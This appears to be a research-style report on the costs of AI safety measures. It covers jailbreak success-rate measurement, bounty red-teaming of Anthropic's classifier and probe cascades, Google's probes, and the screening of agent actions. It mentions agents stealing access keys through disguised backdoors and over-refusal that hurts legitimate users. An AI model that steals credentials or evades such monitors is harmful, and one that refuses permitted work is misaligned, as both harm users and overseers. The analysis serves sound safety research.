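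A delay in release costs the developer the profit that the model would have earned in that time, less whatever is recovered from customers who buy later. At $50 million a month, a three-month delay costs up to $150 million in lost profit. Any further cost depends on the kind of race the company is in. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates competition on performance, on cost and on date. In one scenario, the first system past some threshold improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project that arrives 100 days late then loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, AI comes to dominate the economy over several decades and the date hardly matters. A single dollar figure for three months of delay assumes one of these scenarios, so a curve should show the months of delay separately from the dollar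 costs.

### Counting successful attacks

The most common safety measure is the attack success rate, which a company can use to test a safeguard by trying to misuse its model a thousand times before adding it and again afterward. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why these rates often can't be compared. The rate usually counts goals reached, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each goal, while the old one had its final attempt judged once. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

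Suppose a classifier cuts the chance that each misuse attempt succeeds from 10% to 1% and uses 1% more compute. For someone who tries once, the risk falls by 9 percentage points, which takes 0.11% more compute per point. For someone who tries 392 times, the risk falls from almost 100% to 98%, which takes about 0.5% per point. The same classifier's box on the curve is therefore more than four times as wide in the first case. The first figure suits casual misuse, while the second is closer to the case of a determined attacker with a script, unless the company bans accounts after a few failures.

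The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the comparison. If attacks truly succeed a share α of the time, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and counts a share f of failures as successes, the expected measured success rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time on one system and 46% on the other, because the judge misses successes and miscounts failures at different rates on each.

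Some test questions are harmless. One widely used set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one prompt among the set's ten on political activities whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A developer that stops its model from answering such questions improves its score but makes its product worse, which on a cost curve would look like giving up quality for safety.

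### Test scores and expert estimates

Broader tests of harmful behaviour cover more than jailbreaks, but they average over failures of very different severity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Two models can both score 99.9% even if one fails by telling an offensive joke and the other by explaining how to make a nerve agent.

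*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects to tests that record only whether a model refused or complied, because they ignore whether an agent stayed within the authority its user gave it. It also argues that extra safety training can make a model less safe. A staircase curve can't show such a measure, because the measure's box would need a negative width.

Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe come closest to measuring what people want to reduce. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* compares such probabilities with engineering standards in log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that nothing goes wrong. A system that is 99.9% safe scores about 3, and one that is 99.99% safe scores about 4. This scale is suitable for setting targets but not for adding up risk reductions. Cutting a risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% each gain about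 one unit, but the first removes 9 percentage points of risk and the second only 0.9.

The larger problem is that the estimates rest on little data. Suppose one expert puts the risk from a model at 5% and another at 0.1%, and both think a certain measure would remove a tenth of it. The first expert would estimate that the measure reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points and the second by 0.01, a fiftyfold difference. If they also agree on the share that every other measure would remove, they will rank the measures the same way and disagree only about how much to spend. Expert judgement may therefore be good enough for ranking measures against a single risk, even when it isn't good enough for setting a budget.

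### One curve for each risk

Blocked attacks can't be added up the way greenhouse gas emissions can. Two tonnes of carbon dioxide do twice as much damage as one, and climate scientists can put methane on the same scale by comparing how much each gas warms the planet. But an attacker whose request is blocked can reword it or take it to a rival's model, and a thousand successful requests for insulting poems do less harm than one for a dangerous virus. There is also no physical constant for converting jailbreaks and deception by the model itself into a common unit.

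An average across risks can hide large changes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites tests of a family of models that read text and images. Between the versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, failures caused by language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy about images (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The average of the two rates stayed at about 50%.

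Canale fixes a safety target for each risk and measures the effort needed to reach it, rather than using a common unit. The effort is modelled as aN^α, where N is the model's size, a is a constant and α sets how fast the effort grows with size. In an analysis of adversarial training, which trains a model on sample attacks, the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. In separate experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky statements about how the model would behave, or about three times the effort for a model ten times larger. The exponent for correcting false answers was −0.05, so the effort hardly changed with size.

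These were small experiments with simple tests, and Canale draws no conclusion about frontier models. But they give a practical reason to draw a separate curve for each risk, because a measure with a low cost on a small model may not have a low cost on a larger one, and each risk may change at its own rate. The costs still share a unit, so a developer can add them across curves, as long as it doesn't double-count a classifier that guards against several risks.

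### How the required spending may change with capability

The safety tax falls as models improve if the effort needed for safety grows more slowly than a developer's budget, and rises if that effort grows faster. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this in general terms with a function that gives, for each level of capability, the ratio of safety spending to capability spending needed to keep the risk tolerable. Both kinds of spending are running totals, measured in dollars or months of researchers' time.

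Some technologies have problems that need solving only once. Error-correcting codes, which repair garbled signals, cost very little to apply after engineers had invented them. Other problems continue, as in computer security, where each new system brings new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt thinks most technologies have both kinds, which suggests a ratio that starts low, climbs to a peak and settles at a long-run level. It would start low because a weak technology can do little damage, and climb because a stronger one needs both protection and research into what protection works. It would settle once that research is finished and only the running cost remains.

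With invented numbers, a fixed rule of spending 10% as much on safety as on capabilities would work out like this:

| Capability spending so far | Safety spending needed | Required ratio | Result of a 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | $90 million more than needed |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $4 billion short |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% | Exactly enough |

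The rule looks generous at first and correct at the end, but it fails in between because the company spends the right total too late. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety spending needed for AI, relative to capability spending, to peak when systems are mildly to moderately more capable than humans. He says the difficulty of getting through the peak would depend on its height, suddenness and duration, and on the long-run level. A peak of 0.1% of capability spending would cause little trouble, whereas one of a thousand times capability spending would need very serious coordination between developers.

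Nobody has measured this function for AI, and the essay expresses doubt that capability and safety are single quantities. The function is still useful as a warning that cost curves can go out of date. A curve drawn for today's models describes one point on the function, so a developer that uses it to set next year's safety budget is assuming that the ratio will stay the same.

### Can developers concentrate the tax?

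A company can also vary its safety spending from one action to the next. Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, specially vetted AI agents for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe. If a share s of actions costs k times the usual amount, the total cost rises by s(k − 1), so a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions adds 9.9%.

The share of dangerous actions must be measured by compute rather than by number of actions. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous but each is a long job that uses ten times the usual compute, they account for about 1% of total compute, and a safety measure that multiplies their compute by a hundred nearly doubles the total.

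False alarms matter even more. If 100 of 100,000 equally costly actions are dangerous, a screening system that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones sends 1,099 actions for expensive treatment. This adds 109% to total cost, and nine-tenths of the increase is spent on harmless actions. Missed cases limit the benefit. If the screening misses a fifth of the danger, that fifth remains even if the treatment is perfect.

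Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best available count of high-stakes actions. It examined almost a million tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs code, sends a message or otherwise acts through software, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This supports the idea that high-stakes actions are rare, but the share is eight times Gooen's figure. If all actions otherwise cost the same, making 0.8% of them a hundred times as expensive would raise the total cost by 79%, while making them ten times as expensive would raise it by only 7%.

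An irreversible action also need not be dangerous. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. A harmful plan could consist entirely of steps that each look reversible, and the study used Claude to judge each call separately. The group of actions with the highest average risk score involved stealing access keys through backdoors disguised as ordinary software features. Anthropic suspects that many of these thefts were tests, but a real attacker would have the same reason to disguise them.

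Evidence from a working product is mixed too. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that its classifier needs to review only a small share of agent actions, because lists of permitted commands and sealed-off test environments cover many of the rest. During development, Cursor also looked for cases that the classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others, and usually traced them to vague instructions. Clearer instructions can fix some of these inconsistencies but can't supply missing facts. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that an action's safety often depends on the user's intent and authority, which the input may not show. Deleting an account, for example, can be routine or disastrous depending on whether the owner asked for it.

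Gooen's other proposal, which depends less on prediction, is to arrange the work so that only a few agents can do dangerous things. Companies already give only a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. Similarly, a company could give the password for its main database only to an expensive, closely monitored agent. An ordinary agent that misjudged a deletion then could not carry it out, and the company would not need to recognise the dangerous request in advance.

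This works where causing harm requires a permission that someone can withhold. It is much less useful against a person who collects dangerous knowledge through many innocent-looking questions. In that case, the developer has to screen conversations, as Anthropic does with its two-stage classifiers, and accept some false alarms and misses. Gooen concedes that the argument would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but does not expect that to happen if developers make a decent effort to contain it.

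## Measured costs of safeguards on deployed models

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their published cost data is probably the most complete for any safety measure. Anthropic has reported the compute overhead and refusals for several versions, along with how well each resisted people paid to attack it. Google has published similar research on its Gemini models. The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed the downsides of a much broader filter for a model's users.

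### The 2025 classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic's researchers used a language model to write example conversations about both kinds of subject, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. The classifiers' compute overhead, given earlier as 23%, was 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

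The large human test of the classifiers used a different version, a prototype that about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. Nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a cheaper version from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted subjects. The 23.7% and the 0.38 points come from this later version, which covered only chemical weapons and was tested against automated attacks. The 0.38 points and the 4,720 hours therefore don't belong in the same box on a cost curve, because a box's height and width must come from the same system.

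The human test does provide a fixed cost, the $95,000 that Anthropic paid the attackers, or about $20 an hour. That is far below the $150 an hour assumed for skilled staff in the previous section, because a bounty pays for results rather than hours worked.

It also shows diminishing returns from adding safeguards. On a sample of prompts from the test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a Claude model with safety training but no classifiers. The request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. If both classifiers cost the same to run, the answer classifier costs eight times as much per percentage point of reduction in attack success, because it removes 1.5 points while the request classifier removes 12.

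### Screening with a probe

The first design of the 2026 system used an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it, since some answers look harmless on their own. This made the system harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read the answers.

Screening traffic in two stages reduced the cost because the second classifier ran only on traffic the first passed on. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives the cost as c₁ + f·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic and f is the share that reaches the second. In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the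 cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that total, so reducing its cost offered the largest remaining saving.

The probe described in the first section fills that role with very little computation. For each token a model processes, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harm. The researchers average the totals over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

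In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With c₁ close to zero, the total cost is about 0.055 times that of running the classifier on every exchange. This is about an eighth of the two-stage cascade's 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving Anthropic reports.

For these exchanges, the system combines both opinions:

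final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is the log odds of harm, with natural logarithms used here. If the probe gives a score of 2 (an 88% probability of harm) and the classifier gives −1 (27%), the combined score is 0.65 (about 66%). The system blocks the exchange if the combined score exceeds its threshold. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a set of past attacks, the probe's scores matched the classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other.

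The full system flagged 0.05% of queries in the trial. That is about a third less than the 0.073% of production traffic that a rebuilt version of the first-generation design refused in Anthropic's 2026 tests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the first generation's original rate of 0.38%, but this overstates the improvement because the 0.38% is a share of conversations, not queries, and a conversation can contain many queries.

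The compute figure of about 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of a model that is a fifth as expensive to run, because the classifier itself costs the same either way. Developers that mainly sell small, cheap models could therefore face a higher percentage overhead than Anthropic for the same protection.

### Four systems in one table

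Anthropic paid people to attack four versions and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table gives rates per million queries, converted from published rates such as 0.01871 per thousand.

| System | Compute (dual classifiers = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Rate per million | 95% interval | Production refusals |
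|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% |

Replacing the dual classifiers with the exchange classifier uses 50 more units of compute and removes about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million queries. The marginal cost is therefore about 5.1 units for each vulnerability removed per million queries. If 100 units equal the 2025 overhead of 23.7%, 5.1 units are about 1.2% of the main model's compute.

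The other systems in the table depart from this curve. The two-stage cascade matches the exchange classifier's vulnerability rate with less than a fifth of the compute, and the probe cascade has the lowest compute and the lowest rate of all. The differences among the four systems therefore reflect improving technology rather than one developer using more compute for extra safety. Anyone still running the dual classifiers could switch to the probe cascade and save 96.5 units of compute while removing 13.7 vulnerabilities per million, which makes the switch a negative-cost measure. The probe cascade does slightly worse than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade only on refusals.

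The vulnerability counts are too small to establish the ranking. The intervals in the table assume that attackers find vulnerabilities at random at a constant rate, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. All four intervals contain every rate from 10.0 to 20.5 per million, so the systems could all be equally vulnerable. In that case, the exchange classifier's extra 50 units would not have reduced vulnerability.

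Comparing two systems directly is more sensitive than checking for overlap, but it is also inconclusive here. If the dual classifiers and the probe cascade were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of their 14 vulnerabilities in the probe cascade. Pooling the three later systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the dual classifiers. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the later designs are safer as a group, but there is very little to show which of them is safest. The compute savings are large enough that this uncertainty hardly affects the choice.

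The guarded model also changed between tests. The dual classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the probe cascade guarded Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that this change matters little, at least between the dual and exchange classifiers, because the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is.

The changes to the bounty rules are a more serious problem for the comparison. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, gave attackers practice questions with marking guides and replaced four of the eight target questions. Better-paid and better-informed attackers should find more jailbreaks, which would make the true improvement larger than it appears in the table, but the new questions may also have been harder, which would have the opposite effect. The bounty counts also exclude universal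 jailbreaks that experts working outside the bounty found for the two-stage cascade, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Moving along a single curve

A developer can trace a cost curve for one technology by keeping the design fixed and changing how much it spends. In a two-stage system, this means changing the score at which the probe passes an exchange to the classifier. Lowering that score sends more exchanges to the classifier, so the system costs more to run and usually catches more harmful exchanges.

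*Constitutional Classifiers++* plots such a curve for a probe and a small classifier by replaying a fixed set of past attacks. At one point on the curve, the pair resists attacks better than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, this corresponds to the probe sending roughly 1% of exchanges to the classifier. A live attacker, however, could concentrate on getting past the probe, because the classifier never checks what the probe lets through.

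In experiments by Cunningham and colleagues (2025), the best first stage depended on the compute budget. They compared probes with a detector made by retraining only the final layer of the main model, which reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier using 25% of the main model's compute. The best probes performed better than a classifier using 2% and worse than one using 9%. For commercial reasons, the researchers gave only illustrative compute figures for their own methods, with 0.1% for the least compute-intensive probes and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

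Suppose the second stage uses as much compute as the main model, and the total budget is 5% of the main model's compute. Using the probe as the first stage leaves 4.9% for the second stage, enough to check 4.9% of traffic. The retrained layer is more accurate but leaves only 0.75%. In the experiments, the probe was the better first stage for overheads under 5%, while the retrained layer was generally better at higher overheads. Nobody had attacked these detectors directly, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

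Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% when Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general model, acted as the classifier. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

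On Google's curve, error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of requests to Flash, and rose when it sent more. The extra compute made protection worse, apparently because Flash reversed some of the probe's correct classifications. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings on the curve.

Kramár and colleagues explicitly weight over-refusal against missed attacks. They count a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests as heavily as ten points of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. A point of false alarms on legitimate security questions counts two-fifths as much as a point of missed attacks. A company selling to security professionals might reverse those priorities, and would then choose a different threshold for the same probe and get a different curve.

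Google's figure of one-fiftieth is relative to the cost of the classifier, while Anthropic's 1% is relative to the cost of the main model. Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. On that assumption, one-fiftieth would add about 2%, close to Anthropic's figure. Google has put probes based on this research into its public Gemini products, but the error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

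The research also measured one fixed cost, that of training probes. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts had nearly the same error as long-prompt training (2.53% against 2.38%). A developer with good researchers could therefore avoid most of the extra training cost, while one that copied an older design would have to pay it or accept the failures.

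OpenAI also screens exchanges in two stages. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage identifies the topic, such as biology, and sends only exchanges on high-risk topics to a more expensive check. The paper gives no cost for this system. The overhead probably depends heavily on how many customers work in biology, because the topic filter sends harmless biology questions to the second stage along with dangerous ones.

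### Latency and checks after the answer

Cunningham and colleagues discuss latency but don't measure it. A small classifier can process a prompt at the same time as the main model, so it need not delay the first word of the answer. Some detectors add a question to the end of the prompt and wait for the main model to process it, which takes longer. Two-stage systems delay only the requests that reach the second stage. When the safeguard checks answers, a probe adds less delay than a separate classifier because its scores are ready as the main model generates text, while the classifier must first process that text.

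Suppose, using invented timings, that a model needs 0.8 seconds to read a prompt and a classifier needs 0.3. Running them at the same time adds no delay, but running the classifier first raises the wait to 1.1 seconds. If a second stage takes another half second on 5.5% of requests, it adds less than 0.03 seconds on average across all requests, but the affected users wait the full half second. Because the average doesn't show this, a curve should include the delay for affected requests and their share of traffic.

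A safety check that runs after the reply does not keep the user waiting. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier would flag, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

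Having a model assess a conversation it has already processed is cheap because the results of that processing are cached. At Fable 5.1's list prices, reading 20,000 cached tokens and writing a 50-token assessment costs about $0.0075. Having another model with the same prices read the conversation from scratch would cost about $0.20, or 27 times as much. List prices are not Anthropic's own costs, but they give an idea of the gap.

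The method moves some of the cost from computing to staff. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would catch 780 of them and also flag about 9,990 others, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. Claude gives each conversation a priority score to help reviewers decide where to start, but a person or another system still has to sort through the rest. Self-assessment also cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

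### Costs that fall on users

Over-refusal hardly appears in a developer's compute bill because most of the burden falls on the customer. With Fable 5, Anthropic sends flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this applies to requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Users see a notice when this happens, and rerouting occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data.

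Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's biology filter far too broad, accepting more over-refusal to reduce delay. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general release by weeks or months. At the previous section's example rate of $50 million a month, a six-week delay would cost up to $75 million, so the broad filter would be cheaper unless it drove away more business than that.

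Two months later, Anthropic had rewritten the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Professional work in areas such as virology and drug development still went to a weaker model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a looser rule, since the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code to exploit them. A cost curve should not present that part as technical progress, because a looser rule may reduce protection, whereas a more accurate classifier interrupts users less without doing so.

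The September release also allows an unusually clean measurement of how much safeguards reduce capability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Fable's stricter safeguards therefore seem to lower its score by 5.1 points, or about 8% of Mythos's score. The size of the drop depends on how many of the tasks resemble cybersecurity work, and it would probably be much smaller for office users.

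Outside tests of the original Fable 5 show that safeguards can lower scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals count as failures. On the Vals Index, which combines several tests, counting refusals as failures lowers the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A biologist who relied on the Vals Index figures would badly underestimate the effect on their own work.

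The same filter can affect developers differently depending on their traffic. Suppose a filter reroutes 60% of biology requests and 0.5% of everything else. If biology makes up 2% of one company's traffic, the filter affects 1.7% of its requests. At a company that sells mainly to laboratories, where biology makes up 40% of traffic, it affects 24%. Both companies could run the same classifier with the same compute overhead, but the second would lose far more work.

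*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic doesn't charge for the input when a classifier blocks a request before any answer appears. If Opus 4.8 takes over, Anthropic normally charges 10% of the usual input price, instead of the 125% or 200% that a switch between models would otherwise cost. Anthropic therefore absorbs much of the computing cost of false alarms. But developers who build on Claude have to turn on rerouting for every request, including those from retry buttons and secondary agents, or their users get a plain refusal. Once a conversation has switched, later turns also go to the weaker model, so one false alarm can affect many answers.

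Hidden safeguards are worse for users than visible ones because users can't work around a restriction they don't know about. At launch, Fable 5 could, without telling users, give less effective help with building advanced AI models. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology and its promise to make these safeguards visible. Outsiders also can't measure the cost of a hidden restriction, because they can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

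Some of these costs lead to lost business for the developer. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, and some outside testers withheld their private questions as a result. This loss of privacy doesn't fit any of the five kinds of cost in the first section. Anthropic has since developed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, which suggests that large customers cared about privacy.

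Weak safeguards can be expensive too. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after the launch because of a US export-control order, and the model returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique behind the order in over 99% of cases. If that classifier had been ready at launch and had prevented the order, it would have avoided almost three weeks of lost sales, and its net cost might have been negative even if it annoyed more users.

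## Experiments on the capability cost of safer training

Early experiments suggested that safety training reduces a model's capability only slightly. OpenAI reversed most of InstructGPT's capability losses, and Anthropic then found that training on human feedback mainly hurt small models, while larger ones lost little or improved. GPT-4's exam scores were almost the same before and after this training.

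The loss of capability from safety training therefore seemed likely to shrink as models grew. Since 2025, experiments on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have made this less certain. In some, safety training lowered the models' scores on reasoning tests by 15 to 40 percentage points.

### Large losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to refuse harmful questions. All three derive from the same general model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, but learned to reason from different worked solutions. The safety training was short, with five passes through 1,000 examples. Each example in one dataset, DirectRefusal, contains a harmful question, a brief stock thought and a refusal. The other dataset, sampled from SafeChain, includes a long chain of reasoning before each safe answer.

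The researchers tested the models on competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500). They also asked 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. The results for their main model, s1.1-32B, are in per cent:

| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
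| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain instead | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and also much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal reversed both changes and left the model worse at reasoning than before that training. SafeChain preserved most of its reasoning ability but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

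Training on SafeChain lowers reasoning scores by 7.1 points and harmful answers by 29.6 points, a loss of 0.24 reasoning points for each point of harm removed. Switching to DirectRefusal lowers reasoning by another 23.8 points and harmful answers by another 30.0, a loss of 0.79 reasoning points for each point of harm removed. The marginal loss more than triples, though SafeChain and DirectRefusal are different datasets, not different amounts of one safety measure.

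For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only GPQA as a measure of capability. DirectRefusal lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 15.16 points and that of LIMO by 14.64 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1.01 points, which is two questions out of 198. It lowered LIMO's score by 8.08 points, while LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so in that case the developer would lose capability without reducing harmful answers.

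The exact figures should be read with some caution. AIME has 30 questions, so the drop from 40% to 13.3% means 4 correct answers instead of 12. The harm count also weights every harmful answer equally, and the paper's example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word.

The training itself used little compute, taking about ten minutes on eight H200 chips for DirectRefusal and fifteen for SafeChain. Nearly all of the downside is lost capability, which an estimate based on computing bills would miss.

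### Why later training can erase earlier skills

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which the error on the current examples rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. If safety training comes last and its examples contain no maths, this calculation doesn't measure whether a step makes the model worse at maths.

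For a small step of size η, the change in the maths error is approximately

−η (g_s · g_m)

where g_s is the gradient for safety, g_m is the gradient for maths, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the product is negative, the goals conflict and the safety step raises the maths error. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose g_s = (3, −4), g_m = (0, 2) and η = 0.01. The product is −8, so one step lowers the safety error by about 0.25 but raises the maths error by about 0.08.

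*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats this conflict as one important cause of the alignment tax and names others, including poor data and badly calibrated refusals. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, focus on the data. Safety examples usually come from another model or from human writers, so the model being trained picks up an unfamiliar style along with the refusals. They tested s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. As the number of DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600, its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% and its answers to maths problems became less and less like its original ones.

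The SafeChain results fit this explanation. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek-derived model lost the least capability from training on it. However, that model's rate of harmful answers fell by only 8.6 points, so the training may have changed it less.

### Repairs and the losses that remain

To reduce the capability loss from safety training, Xie and colleagues have the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. They keep the original example if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers), this method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score by 30.2 points with the DirectRefusal dataset, 21.2 points with R1-ACT, whose examples assess harm step by step, and only 3.4 points with STAR-1. With all three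 datasets, the model still scored 9 to 16 points below its average before safety training.

Some of the recovered skill came with a loss of safety. On one set of jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers after DirectRefusal training was 1.2% with the original examples and 8.8% with the rewritten ones.

The best result came from combining rewritten examples with low-rank training, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly above the original 57.8%, and the average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. The result needs repeating because it comes from one dataset and one model, and low-rank training with the original examples produced no safety gain. Low-rank training alone also doesn't reliably prevent capability loss. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, it left a Qwen model worse at following instructions than ordinary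 fine-tuning did.

That paper's fix, gradient projection, removes the part of the safety gradient that would affect other skills. In the toy example, it changes g_s from (3, −4) to (3, 0). The step no longer raises the maths error, but it lowers the safety error by 0.09 instead of 0.25, so protecting maths slows safety learning by almost two-thirds.

On a real model, the researchers estimated which directions to protect from small samples of general data and updated the estimate during training. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the instruction-following score of Qwen2.5-7B from 64.3% to 57.3%, while projection kept it at 63.0%. The score on a test of robustness to altered wording fell from 77.6% to 69.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, and projection recovered almost none of that loss. The protected data covered helpfulness and truthfulness, so a developer has to know in advance which skills it wants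 to keep. Training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, which was 61% longer than ordinary fine-tuning (1 hour 49 minutes) but shorter than mixing in general data (4 hours 5 minutes).

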